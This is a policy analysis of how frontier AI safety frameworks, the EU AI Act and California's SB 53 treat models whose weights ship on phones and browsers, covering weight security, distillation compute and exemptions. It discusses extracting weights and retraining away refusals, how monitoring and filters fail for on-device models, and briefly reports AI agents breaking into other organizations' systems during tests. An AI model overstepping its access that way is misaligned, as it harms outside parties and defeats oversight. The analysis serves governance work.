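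It is harder to tell which safety framework applies when one company distills another's model. One account describes Apple's current models as distilled from Google's Gemini. Google's framework would cover Gemini, and Apple's access to Gemini might count as a deployment outside Google. But the distilled models belong to Apple, and the framework's text does not extend Google's thresholds to models that other companies train on Gemini's outputs.

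### Deployment, release and theft

Google DeepMind defines external deployments as "model releases to entities outside of Google", ranging from small private trials to general releases to the public. Putting Gemini Nano on phones and offering a chatbot on a website both fit this definition, because Google uses "release" here for any way of making a model available. If a covered model has reached a threshold, Google must therefore judge the remaining risk acceptable before shipping the model, as it must before hosting it.

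Elsewhere in the document, Google refers to the "open release of model weights", and it is unclear whether this covers a model shipped on users' devices. "Open" suggests that the developer publishes the weights on purpose and lets people use them, and Google could fairly say that it has never done this with Gemini Nano. But Google protects weights because anyone who has them may be able to remove the model's safeguards, and that reason applies to Nano too.

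OpenAI's phrase "releasing weights" omits the word "open", so it more easily covers shipping weights on users' devices. The wording matters most in the rules on testing. OpenAI wants its tests to approximate the full capability that a determined misuser could get out of the model, and tells its evaluators to match the access such a person would have, for example by "doing finetuning if the weights will be released". If OpenAI counted shipping as release, its testers would fine-tune the model to see how dangerous it could become. Otherwise, they might test only a version with its refusals removed, and miss what someone could achieve by training an extracted copy on, say, virology papers.

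A model could then be below the High threshold in one test and above it in the other. Whether shipping counts as release can therefore determine whether the developer finds out that a model is dangerous, as well as what protections a dangerous model needs.

In its legal document, OpenAI promises to take a model's "release and distribution strategy" into account when it chooses safety measures, so it could treat shipping a model on devices as a special case. The document also describes security for "unreleased model weights", including encryption, detailed access logs and physical inspections of the hosting site, but doesn't say when weights count as released. If weights on a phone count as released, these protections no longer apply to them; otherwise, OpenAI has to protect them in ways that are impractical on a user's phone.

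Anthropic's recommendations describe two main routes to misuse, people's use of its products and "theft of model weights". Extracting a model from a phone one owns isn't as clearly theft as hacking into a data center to take one. A later passage refers to unauthorized access to models, which fits this case better. Anthropic also requires its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, to review major contracts such as deployment partnerships. This would presumably include a deal to put a Claude model on another company's phones, though the policy contains no specific rule for such a deal.

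### Security levels for weights

Google and Anthropic both describe security using levels from RAND, an American research organization. Higher levels are meant to protect model weights from more capable attackers. Google uses RAND's goals but not its detailed lists of measures, and quotes RAND's warning that the lists are not a complete standard.

| Developer | Threshold | Security for the weights |
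|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Tracked level for weapons | No particular level |
| Google DeepMind | Critical levels for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation | Security Level 2+ |
| Google DeepMind | AI progress speeds up substantially because of the model | Security Level 3 |
| Google DeepMind | Full automation of AI research teams | Security Level 4 |
| OpenAI | High | A list of required practices, including strict access limits, constant monitoring and outside audits |
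| OpenAI | Critical | No standard in the 2025 text, and a halt to development until one exists |
| Anthropic | Known chemical and biological weapons | Its existing "ASL-3" protections; recommends that the industry guard against opportunistic theft |
| Anthropic | Novel chemical and biological weapons | At least ASL-3; recommends roughly RAND Level 4 for the industry |
| Anthropic | Automated research in key fields | Ambitious security research; recommends roughly RAND Level 4 for the industry |

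Google added Security Level 2+, which builds on RAND's Level 2 with defenses against insiders and well-resourced non-government groups. Google DeepMind's examples include background checks for staff with sensitive access, teams that look for insider threats, simulated attacks by skilled adversaries, and a 24-hour response team. Level 3 may add measures to prevent any one person from accessing the weights alone, and Level 4 may isolate the weights and strengthen the data center that holds them.

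Simulated attacks still apply to weights stored on a phone, but most of these measures do not. Google can't run background checks on everyone who buys a Pixel. A rule that no one may access the weights alone makes little sense when one person owns the device, can take it apart and can keep trying for as long as they like. The response team can't respond to an attempt on an offline phone, because the phone sends no alert to Google.

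Secure hardware may stop most phone owners, but Level 2+ is meant to resist well-resourced groups. Such a group can buy a hundred phones and destroy ninety-nine while learning how to break into the last. A mass-market phone seems very unlikely to meet that standard today, and Levels 3 and 4 are even harder to meet.

Google's reasons for choosing Level 2+ also depend on the weights being in its own data centers. Google argues that the people who would gain the most help with weapons have low or medium resources, so they are unlikely to be capable of a major theft. That is a fair argument about a data center, but if the model is on a phone, someone with more skill can extract it and post it online, where people with few resources can download it.

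Anthropic relied on a similar assumption in 2025, when it decided that its ASL-3 security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders. The policy's changelog explains that the relevant weapons threats involve large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and that Anthropic thought a universal jailbreak was more likely than theft to make this possible. That is plausible for a hosted model, but people with a leaked copy of a model shipped on devices would not need a jailbreak.

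### Safeguards against misuse on a device

The frameworks also require protection against people who misuse a model through its ordinary interface. OpenAI lets a developer argue in three ways, separately or in combination, that a model has this protection. *Robustness* means that users can't get dangerous help from the model, perhaps because it refuses and resists jailbreaks. *Usage monitoring* means that someone will catch misusers before they do too much harm. *Trust-based access* means that only people who are unlikely to misuse the model can reach it.

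Robustness is the only safeguard available for a model on millions of phones, and it is weaker there because someone can retrain the model to stop refusing. OpenAI also lists methods that remove dangerous knowledge from the model, such as filtering its training data. These are more promising because they may leave little for someone misusing the model to recover.

OpenAI's recent measures for its most capable models rely even more on hosting. Constantin describes a monitoring system that samples every token (a word or part of a word) as the model works and is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying activity. It adds about 20% to the computing cost. OpenAI requires it for one major kind of training on models at least as capable as Sol, and has applied it whenever its Astra model uses tools. A phone might be able to run a much simpler detector, but someone would still have to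 receive the alarm and be able to stop the model.

OpenAI argues that many manipulation risks, such as campaigns to influence elections, are better handled by monitoring after release than by testing beforehand. That is reasonable for a hosted chatbot, but a model shipped to users' devices that writes persuasive political messages would get little testing for this ability before release and no effective monitoring afterward.

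### A 4-billion-weight model in three frameworks

Suppose Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each distill a 4-billion-weight model from a larger hosted one and plan to ship it, encrypted, inside a phone's operating system. In one case, the model is below every threshold in its developer's safety framework, even after evaluators have retrained it to be as dangerous as they can make it. In another, it can give a novice substantial help with a known biological weapon or automate attacks on well-defended computers.

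| Framework | Below every threshold | At a biological threshold | At a cyber threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Permits shipping | Permits it only through an exception to the recommended security | As for biology |
| OpenAI | Permits shipping | Very hard to satisfy, but no express ban | As for biology |
| Anthropic | Permits shipping and reports on it later | Conflicts with the company's plan, but leaders decide | No specific threshold |

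In the first case, Google would probably not need a full assessment, because the model isn't at the frontier. If it did one anyway and found that the model had reached no tracked or critical level, Google DeepMind would treat the model as an acceptable risk to deploy, regardless of how it would reach users.

OpenAI would first ask whether the model had a plausible chance of reaching a threshold. If the larger model was below High, OpenAI would normally stop there, based on the footnote on distillation. If it was High, OpenAI would have good reason to run its tests, and the committee would decide whether the framework required them. Anthropic could ship the model and include its test results in the next Risk Report. All three would therefore permit shipping, which seems right if the model really is below every threshold.

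The second case is harder. A small model specialized in biology might reach the critical level without being near Google's frontier in general ability, so Google's framework might never require the test that would reveal it. If Google ran the test anyway and found that the model had reached that level, it would need safeguards that reduced the risk to an acceptable level, a written safety case, and approval from the responsible internal body. It would also have to take into account that a large public deployment generally carries more risk than a small private one.

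Google would also have to address the security of the weights, and a phone can't provide Security Level 2+. The framework lets Google judge instead that a lower level of security is adequate, for example because other models with similar abilities have no better protection. Google can also judge that "the benefits of the open release of model weights outweigh the risks", which would let it deliberately publish a dangerous model. The framework gives no test for deciding when the benefits are large enough. If Google said that shipping a model on devices wasn't an open release, it would have to rely on the first option.

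The same conclusion follows from the cyber threshold, although Google gives a different reason for choosing Level 2+. It expects automated defenses and social adaptation to limit the damage from a stolen model, and doesn't think the benefits of higher security would outweigh the harm to innovation. That argument also strengthens the case for shipping a model with hacking abilities, but only if defenders have time to adapt before a copy gets out.

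OpenAI comes closest to prohibiting the release of weights on users' devices. For models that reach its High threshold in biology or cybersecurity, it requires strong security, and strong safeguards against misuse before external deployment. It says access to these models must be strictly limited, which is hard to reconcile with putting one on users' phones. OpenAI would also have to show that the safeguards left on the device were sufficient by themselves.

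A determined lawyer could still argue that OpenAI's framework allows the company to put the weights of a model at the High threshold on users' devices. The security practices mostly concern OpenAI's own employees, buildings and suppliers, and the company could follow nearly all of them while sending the weights to millions of customers. The framework also treats releasing weights as a change that may call for new reports, which implies that OpenAI might sometimes approve a release. The text would be clearer if it said that a model at the High threshold may not go to users' devices unless specified conditions hold.

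At the threshold for known weapons, Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. These include filters that check requests and replies, and access controls for trusted users who are exempt from the filters. Someone who extracted the weights could run the model without either protection, so shipping the model on devices would depart from the plan. But Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make the final judgment on whether its protections are adequate. No threshold in Anthropic's table applies to hacking, so the company would have to rely on its general commitment to identify and analyze catastrophic risks.

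The developer makes all of these decisions. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, welcomes the new tracked levels and Security Level 2+, but criticizes the framework for relying on internal judgment with limited external accountability. That reliance matters more for shipped models than for hosted ones, because the framework specifies less about them and the developer can't reverse a mistake by switching off a server.

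### Clauses on rivals' models

All three companies leave some room to consider what rivals have already made available. The argument is that one more copy on a phone may add little risk if an equally dangerous model is already free to download. The companies' clauses allow quite different things.

OpenAI has the most explicit clause on responding to other developers' releases. It may lower its required safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another frontier developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable protections. It must judge that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk and publicly acknowledge the change. To avoid a race to the bottom, OpenAI also requires itself to keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer" and share information to support this.

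That condition works well when the rival hosts its model. If the rival filters half of all dangerous requests, for example, OpenAI has to do better than that. But the condition is very easy to meet when the rival releases open weights, because such a rival has no server-side safeguards and no security for its weights. OpenAI could ship an equally capable model with encryption and a local filter, and plausibly claim to be more protective. Any constraint would then have to come mostly from the other conditions, especially the judgment about overall risk. The public acknowledgment would also help, because outsiders could challenge the decision.

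When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, the framework also has it consider the baseline risk from other companies' models that have crossed the thresholds. The framework does not attach the three conditions to this step. In principle, the group could accept weaker protections for a shipped model because of a rival's release, without formally lowering the requirements or announcing the decision.

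Google's clauses are looser. When Google DeepMind assesses the risk left after its safeguards, it can consider whether other public models are equally capable and less well protected. For weights, it can accept security that matches what other developers apply to similar models. It doesn't have to acknowledge this publicly or add extra protection. Open-weight models have no security to match, so almost any encrypted phone model would pass that comparison.

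Google's framework could also allow circular reasoning. OpenAI's clause requires a release by "another frontier AI model developer". Google gives a non-Google model as its example in one passage, but its security clauses refer to other models without saying who made them. Google could publish a capable Gemma model and later cite it as a reason to ship a similar Gemini Nano with weak protection. Shipping Nano that way might be sensible once the Gemma model was public, but releasing the Gemma model would need its own justification.

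Anthropic sets procedural requirements instead. If it believes that AI systems like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry, and it defends going ahead partly because rivals add to that risk anyway, it must explain how its models and protections compare with its rivals'. It must also describe the benefits of proceeding and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, its board and Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to what others have done.

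In their threshold definitions, OpenAI measures biological help against the tools available in 2021, and Google measures misuse against a world without generative AI. A developer using these definitions can't argue that its phone model is below the threshold because someone else has published an equally dangerous one. It has to accept that the model is over the threshold and then defend an exception.

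### Published test results

OpenAI publishes detailed results for its flagship models. The table of contents in its card for GPT-6.2 lists separate groups of tests for High and Critical biological capability, Critical cybersecurity and High self-improvement, followed by sections on safeguards. In its framework, the company promises results of this kind for "major deployments" but doesn't define the phrase. A small model inside an operating system could reach far more people than most chatbots, but a company that thinks mainly about capability might not consider it major.

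Google DeepMind commits to less disclosure. It aims to inform governments when a model has reached a critical level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, and it may inform other organizations. Its disclosure rules don't require it to publish dangerous-capability results for a model below the thresholds. Google could therefore ship Gemini Nano without publishing such results and still comply with its framework.

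Testing a related open model can fill part of this gap. Anyone may download Gemma 4, retrain it and measure what it can do. The results would be reasonable, though not conclusive, evidence about Gemini Nano 4. Apple has not named an open model related to its own, so outsiders depend more on what Apple publishes.

Anthropic's approach would be the most informative if it shipped a model on users' devices, because its Risk Reports include capability tests for every publicly deployed model. But even a full set of results can mislead if the tests don't reflect the access people would have to the model. For example, a high refusal rate in the finished product is weak evidence of what an extracted copy could do after retraining.

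### Why small models get so little attention

There are good reasons for the frameworks to leave out weights on users' devices. The frameworks are about extreme harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model that summarizes notifications is nowhere near causing that. Skilled evaluators are scarce, and testing a phone model takes time they could spend on a hosted model that can find unknown security flaws. Writing rules for every unlikely case would also make the frameworks longer and harder to follow.

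This justifies light testing of today's small models, but it doesn't justify having no rule for future ones. Capabilities can cross thresholds quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that even without safeguards, its most advanced models were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. By September 2026, less than 17 months later, Astra had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the higher of OpenAI's two thresholds, according to the company's *Path to Astra*. Small models lag behind the frontier, but nobody knows how far behind they will be in dangerous skills.

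OpenAI's 2025 framework had no security standard for Critical models, and the company expected to update the document before any model reached that level. On August 7, 2026, before it had made that update, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. It tightened its security, added protection for the weights and paused internal work that didn't yet meet the new requirements. Eleven days later, it said it was rewriting the framework.

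OpenAI could respond this way because Astra was still on the company's own computers, not on millions of phones. The frameworks generally assume that a developer can learn from experience and adjust. Google updates its risk assessments after deployment, Anthropic reviews its models every few months, and OpenAI treats its test results as a lower bound on what people may later get a model to do. A developer that ships a model on users' devices has to allow for those later discoveries before release.

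A framework could fill this gap with a short rule that, by default, treats shipping a model's weights on users' devices as releasing them, for both testing and security. Small models far below the thresholds would pass after a modest check. A model near a threshold would get the retraining tests that OpenAI already prescribes for released weights. If the developer still wanted to ship that model, it would have to say openly which exception it was using.

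## Shipped models under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is a law, unlike safety frameworks, which developers write themselves and can change when they like. The Act has been in force since August 2024 and applies to any company that puts an AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office.

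The Act has no separate category for models on users' devices. A company's duties depend on whether it has placed a general-purpose model on the market, whether the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, and whether the model is open source. A proprietary phone model can be on the market without being open source, and a leak of its weights doesn't make it open source.

### Placing a model on the market

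Under the Act, a company places a model on the market when it first makes the model available in the EU for distribution or use as part of a commercial activity. This includes models supplied for free, such as one that comes with a free browser. Recital 97, in the explanatory text before the Act's articles, lists several ways to place a model on the market, including software libraries, programming interfaces, direct downloads and physical copies.

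The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add more examples, including a model uploaded to a public repository, offered through a programming interface, copied onto a customer's own infrastructure, or "integrated into a mobile application" that reaches EU users through app stores. A phone app, a cloud service and a sealed server in a bank therefore all count, even though a different party holds the weights in each case.

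The recital also covers browsers and operating systems, although they aren't among the examples. If a company builds its own model into its own AI system and markets the system, the model counts as marketed too. The law firm Bird & Bird, in *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, calls this a "rather hidden but significant legal fiction". The European Commission's *General FAQ* is broader and includes "integration into applications, or other means". The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but it is hard to see how Google could argue that it hasn't marketed Gemini Nano in Chrome, or Microsoft that it hasn't marketed Phi Silica in Windows.

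The duties fall on the *provider*, the company that develops the model, or has someone develop it, and markets it under its own name. Suppose Google gives Gemini Nano to a phone maker outside the EU, which then sells phones with the model in France. On the Commission's reading, Google is still the provider unless it has clearly ruled out distribution in the EU, in which case the phone maker becomes the provider.

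App developers who adapt a shipped model rarely take on these duties. The Commission treats them as providers only if they change the model significantly, and its rough test is whether the change used more than a third of the original model's training compute. Training a small adapter on a thousand examples takes far less.

### The compute thresholds

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently do a wide range of tasks, and can be built into many different products. Under the Commission's rough test, a model is probably general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 arithmetic operations (FLOP) and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video.

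The compute threshold has exceptions in both directions. A model that can only transcribe speech isn't general-purpose, even if training it took 10^24 FLOP, so most of the small specialized models on a phone are outside these rules. A model below the threshold can still be general-purpose if it is unusually versatile.

The Act itself sets a second threshold, at 10^25 FLOP. Above it, the law presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and classifies it as a model with systemic risk. The provider then has to test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure it against theft.

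For many large language models, the Commission accepts a simple estimate of training compute:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per weight for each token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more.

Take a hypothetical phone model with 3 billion weights, trained on 14 trillion tokens:

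C ≈ 6 × (3 × 10^9) × (14 × 10^12) ≈ 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP

This model's training compute is two and a half times the general-purpose threshold and about one-fortieth of the systemic-risk threshold. The Commission allows providers' estimates to be off by 30%, which wouldn't move the model across either threshold. A developer would have to train it on about 556 trillion tokens to reach the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations.

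| Model | Weights | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP | Above 10^23? | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed model in the guidelines | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 7.5 × 10^22 | No | No |
| Unnamed model in the guidelines | 0.6 billion | 36 trillion | 1.3 × 10^23 | Yes | No |
| Hypothetical phone model | 3 billion | 14 trillion | 2.5 × 10^23 | Yes | No |
| Hypothetical laptop model | 14 billion | 14 trillion | 1.2 × 10^24 | Yes | No |
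| Hypothetical model with 20 billion weights, all active | 20 billion | 14 trillion | 1.7 × 10^24 | Yes | No |

Size alone doesn't determine whether a model crosses the lower threshold, since the model with 600 million weights is above it and the one with 3.8 billion is below it. The formula is for models that use all their weights on every token, so it would overstate the compute for a model like Apple's AFM 3 Core Advanced, which activates only some of its 20 billion weights at a time. On these figures, even the larger models now arriving on laptops would be well below the threshold for systemic risk.

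### How the guidelines count distillation and synthetic data

The simple estimate leaves out compute that may have been used to run a larger model to help train the small one. The Commission counts only compute that directly changes the model's weights toward the 10^23 threshold, but it counts nearly all compute that adds to the model's abilities before deployment toward the 10^25 threshold.

The most important exclusion is the compute used to train the parent model in distillation. The total for a phone model distilled from Gemini therefore leaves out the large amount of compute used to train Gemini. This makes sense as a measure of the compute used to train the small model itself, but it makes compute a weaker guide to danger, because the small model can still inherit Gemini's abilities. Developers rely heavily on distillation for phone models, so the threshold is least informative for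 those models.

Synthetic data is training material generated by another model. Unless the data is publicly accessible, the provider must include the compute used to generate it in the model's training compute, even for samples the provider discarded. For example, if a model generates 100 answers and the provider trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts.

This could change the answer for the hypothetical phone model. Suppose a parent with 500 billion weights writes some of the phone model's training data. Each token takes the parent about 10^12 operations (two per weight), so it would have to write roughly 9.7 trillion tokens to push the phone model over 10^25. If the developer kept all of those tokens, they would make up more than two-thirds of the training data, which seems like a lot. But if it kept only one in ten, the training data would need to include fewer than 1 trillion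 tokens of private synthetic data.

Distillation that copies the parent's probabilities for each next word raises a similar problem, because the parent has to process the training text. For 14 trillion tokens, the same parent would use about 1.4 × 10^25 operations, which is over the threshold before the phone model's own training is added. A parent with 100 billion weights would use only about 3 × 10^24. The guidelines don't mention this processing specifically. They exclude the compute used to train the parent, not the compute used to run it, and their general rule is to count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. The natural reading is that this processing counts, but a provider could dispute that.

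The method of shrinking a model also matters. Some developers start a small model from parts of a large model's weights. The provider must then count the compute used to train the original weights, so a phone model cut from a systemic-risk model would already exceed the compute threshold for systemic risk. A quantized copy of a systemic-risk model is still the same model, because the Commission treats changes a provider makes to its own model after the main training run as part of that model's lifecycle.

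Distillation is harder to fit into this scheme, and the Commission lists it among the techniques that make it difficult to distinguish one model from another. A distilled model seems to count as new if it has had its own large training run. Otherwise it might legally be a version of its parent, and its maker would then have to meet the obligations for models with systemic risk, however few operations the distillation took.

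A phone model that did cross the threshold might not stay classified for long. Its provider would have to notify the Commission within two weeks, but could argue that the model is much weaker than the most advanced ones, which should be easy to show for a model with 3 billion weights. The provider couldn't cite encryption or filters, because the Commission doesn't accept safeguards as a reason to remove the classification.

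The Commission can designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. That standard rises as models improve, so it has the same weakness as Google's definition of a frontier model. The Act's definition of systemic risk also mentions a model's reach, which a model on hundreds of millions of devices certainly has. But the definition ties systemic risk to high-impact capabilities too, so reach alone probably wouldn't be enough.

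### What an ordinary provider has to do

The provider of a general-purpose model without systemic risk must keep technical documentation for the AI Office and give information to companies that build on the model. It must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. A provider based outside the EU must appoint a representative there.

These rules do not require the provider to find out whether the model can help someone make a biological weapon, or to protect the weights. Most of today's device-shipped language models are probably in this group, so their providers mainly have to complete paperwork to put them on the EU market.

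Providers of models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply with the Act. The Commission treats later work on a model as part of the same model, so an update to an older AI model shipped on phones may not end this grace period. A replacement with its own large training run would be a new model and would have to comply from the start.

### The open-source exemption

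The Act exempts providers of open-source models from some of these duties if every condition in the table holds. They don't need the two sets of documentation or the EU representative, but they still need the copyright policy and the training summary.

| Condition | Requirement | Proprietary shipped model | The same model after a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| License | Anyone may obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model | Fails | Still fails |
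| No monetization | Nobody has to pay for those rights | Doesn't grant the rights at all | No change |
| Public weights | The weights are public in a form people can use | Fails if they are available only inside the product | Arguably met |
| Published information | The architecture and instructions for use are public | Usually incomplete | May still be incomplete |
| No systemic risk | The model doesn't have that classification | Met by the hypothetical phone model | No change |

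The Commission says that a license isn't free and open source if any of the four rights is missing. A phone owner has permission only to use the product, and someone who posts extracted weights on Hugging Face can't grant the missing rights because that person doesn't own them.

Google could try to benefit from a leak of Gemini Nano. The Act requires that the weights "are made publicly available" but doesn't specify by whom, so Google might argue that the people who posted them had met this condition on its behalf. It would still fail the license requirement, and possibly the requirement to publish information about the model. The Commission expects that information to cover what the model can and can't do and how to build it into other software, which a file of weights alone doesn't provide.

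Publishing weights on purpose doesn't always qualify a model for the Act's open-source exemptions. A license that allows only research, or that requires large companies to pay, disqualifies it. Apple's adapter toolkit, which gave paying members of its developer program the weights of an earlier on-device model, would fail for similar reasons. A developer can still check users' identities for security and place proportionate restrictions on especially dangerous uses.

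If Gemma 4 meets the exemption's other conditions, its Apache license lets Google skip documentation that it would owe for the closely related Gemini Nano 4, even though Gemma is easier to misuse. The exemption is meant to encourage research and innovation rather than to prevent misuse, and it assumes that people can learn about an open model by examining it.

EU law can therefore treat a shipped model as marketed but not open, and very likely treats Gemini Nano that way. Shipping such a model can still be a de facto release.

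### The Code of Practice and weaker models

Providers can show that they comply with the Act by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that independent experts prepared and the Commission has endorsed. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) is relevant only to providers of models with systemic risk, so it does not cover the hypothetical phone model.

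If a company did ship a systemic-risk model on phones, Commitment 6 of the Code, reproduced on the website *AI Act Documents*, would require it to protect the model against "unauthorised releases, unauthorised access, and/or model theft". According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the required measures include keeping a registry of all devices and locations that hold the weights, preventing unauthorized copying to devices the company doesn't manage, and restricting entry to its data centers.

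The company doesn't manage a customer's phone in any ordinary sense. It might argue that it authorized copying the weights when it shipped the phone, but it would still have to stop the phone's owner from accessing them.

The security duty ends when the weights become "publicly available for download", and it is unclear whether shipping a model counts. Chrome downloads weights to any suitable computer, and users don't have to identify themselves to Google first. Under a literal reading, that could end the duty on launch day. The drafters more likely meant deliberate publication, in which case the duty continues and a company probably can't meet it on a mass-market phone. A company could reasonably want an answer from the AI Office before shipping such a model.

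The Code also exempts a model from Commitment 6 if its capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" whose weights the public can download. This is because a thief gains little by stealing a model when a better one is free. A phone model that reached 10^25 FLOP because of synthetic data would almost certainly qualify, since far larger open-weight models exist.

The wording leaves several gaps. It compares overall capabilities, so it doesn't settle the case of a small model that is worse than an open one at nearly everything but better at designing pathogens. It doesn't require the open model to come from another company, so it allows the same circular reasoning as Google's framework. It also doesn't exclude leaked models, so if someone posted a stolen model online, other companies might be able to use it as their comparison.

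The exemption removes only the security commitment, so the provider must still assess the model's risks and keep them acceptable. To qualify, a model must be worse than the open one, not just match it.

### Signatories and enforcement

Kroet (2025) reported that 26 companies, including Google and Microsoft, were among the first to sign the Code, and that Meta had refused because it thought the Code restricted innovation. TechInformed noted that no Chinese companies were on the list of signatories. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* also lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Mistral, and says that xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter. The page doesn't list Apple or Samsung.

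Apple's absence from the Code's signatories matters most here because Apple ships its own models and has published less about them than Google has about Gemma. Companies that don't sign the Code must still obey the Act. The Commission expects them to explain how their own measures compare with the Code, and warns that they may receive more requests for information.

Enforcement began on August 2, 2026. The Commission can now demand information, test models itself, order a provider to reduce risks or recall a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

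Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. He says the Office now expects providers to have checked whether their models are general-purpose or pose systemic risk. This is the same calculation as for the phone model, and outsiders usually can't check the answer because companies don't publish the number of training tokens. An open letter summarized by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* complains that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and calls on the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute.

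The most prominent cases so far concern hosted models. In October, the AI Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had broken into other organizations' systems during tests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, says the questions covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reported on December 6 that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission said it had only sent requests and was still assessing the replies.

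Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers those incidents, because it exempts research and the agents escaped during testing. A company that ships a model to phones can't claim that exemption, since the model is already on the market. The company would also have very little to say about monitoring.

The EU has amended the Act since the guidelines came out. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes a package of changes called the AI Omnibus. The package delays the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those built into regulated products, until December 2027 or August 2028. From December 2, 2026, it also bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. None of the changes described in the report alters the compute thresholds or the open-source exemption.

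The Commission has also become more willing to talk about recalls. In September, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The provider of a hosted model could comply with a recall by switching off access in the EU, but if the model had shipped on devices, the provider would have to send an update that deletes the file from every phone and computer. The update wouldn't reach extracted copies.

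## Shipped models under American and Chinese rules

The United States has no federal statute on the safety of advanced AI models, so the binding rules come from the states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows a year later. Illinois has enacted a similar law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). All three laws mainly require developers to disclose how they handle serious risks.

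California's definition of deployment covers shipped models. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines deploying a frontier model as making it available to a third party for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". A phone owner uses the model, and app developers combine it with their own programs. The law excludes only third parties who get the model mainly to develop or evaluate it.

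When a developer deploys a new frontier model, it must publish a transparency report with the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million, counting its affiliates, must also include a summary of its tests for catastrophic risk, and must publish and follow a safety framework.

California law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A model could do this by giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, for example. The law disregards information that people can already find in "a source other than a foundation model". A developer therefore can't discount its phone model's dangerous advice on the grounds that a free open-weight model gives the same advice.

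### Two readings of "unreleased"

SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to describe how the developer secures "unreleased model weights" from unauthorized modification or transfer. The law doesn't define "unreleased", so it is unclear whether the duty covers weights inside a phone or browser.

SB 53 also uses "release" for models, since every transparency report must give a release date, even for a model that the developer only hosts. But releasing a model must differ from releasing its weights. Otherwise, the security duty would end when a hosted chatbot went on sale, even though its weights would then be most worth stealing.

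That leaves two plausible readings. On the first, a developer releases weights when it gives them to the public in any form. Shipping a phone with the model on it would count, and the duty would end. The advantage of this reading is that developers wouldn't have to guard a file that millions of people already have. On the second, a developer releases weights only when it lets people take them and use them as they like. Google hasn't done that with Gemini Nano, so copying the weights out of Chrome would be an unauthorized transfer.

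The second reading is probably better. The clause covers transfers by "external parties", a term that fits a phone owner who defeats the encryption. The first reading would also let a company end its security duty by shipping a file it had promised never to publish.

Even so, the second reading wouldn't stop a company from shipping a dangerous model. SB 53 sets no minimum level of security, so a developer could describe its encryption, publicly admit that a skilled owner might break it, and ship the model anyway. But the law prohibits materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and in good faith, so a company would need some basis for claiming that its encryption kept the weights safe.

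California requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights counts as one only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If someone extracted the weights and posted them online, the developer would not have to report the leak until a person was hurt.

### Why phone models fall below the threshold

These questions do not arise for today's phone models, because SB 53 applies only to foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Training the hypothetical 3-billion-weight phone model in the EU calculation takes about 1/400 of that number, and training the 20-billion-weight model takes about 1/60.

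California counts the compute used for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification of an earlier model. As in the EU, the total for a phone model cut from a frontier model's weights should therefore include the parent's training compute, but the total for a distilled model probably shouldn't. Only the first phone model would then be covered, even if both had the same dangerous abilities.

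California's framework and transparency report requirements apply only to a developer's frontier models, as does its rule against misleading statements. Training a very large model therefore doesn't bring a company's small models under the law. California encourages frontier developers to report critical safety incidents involving their other models, but doesn't require it.

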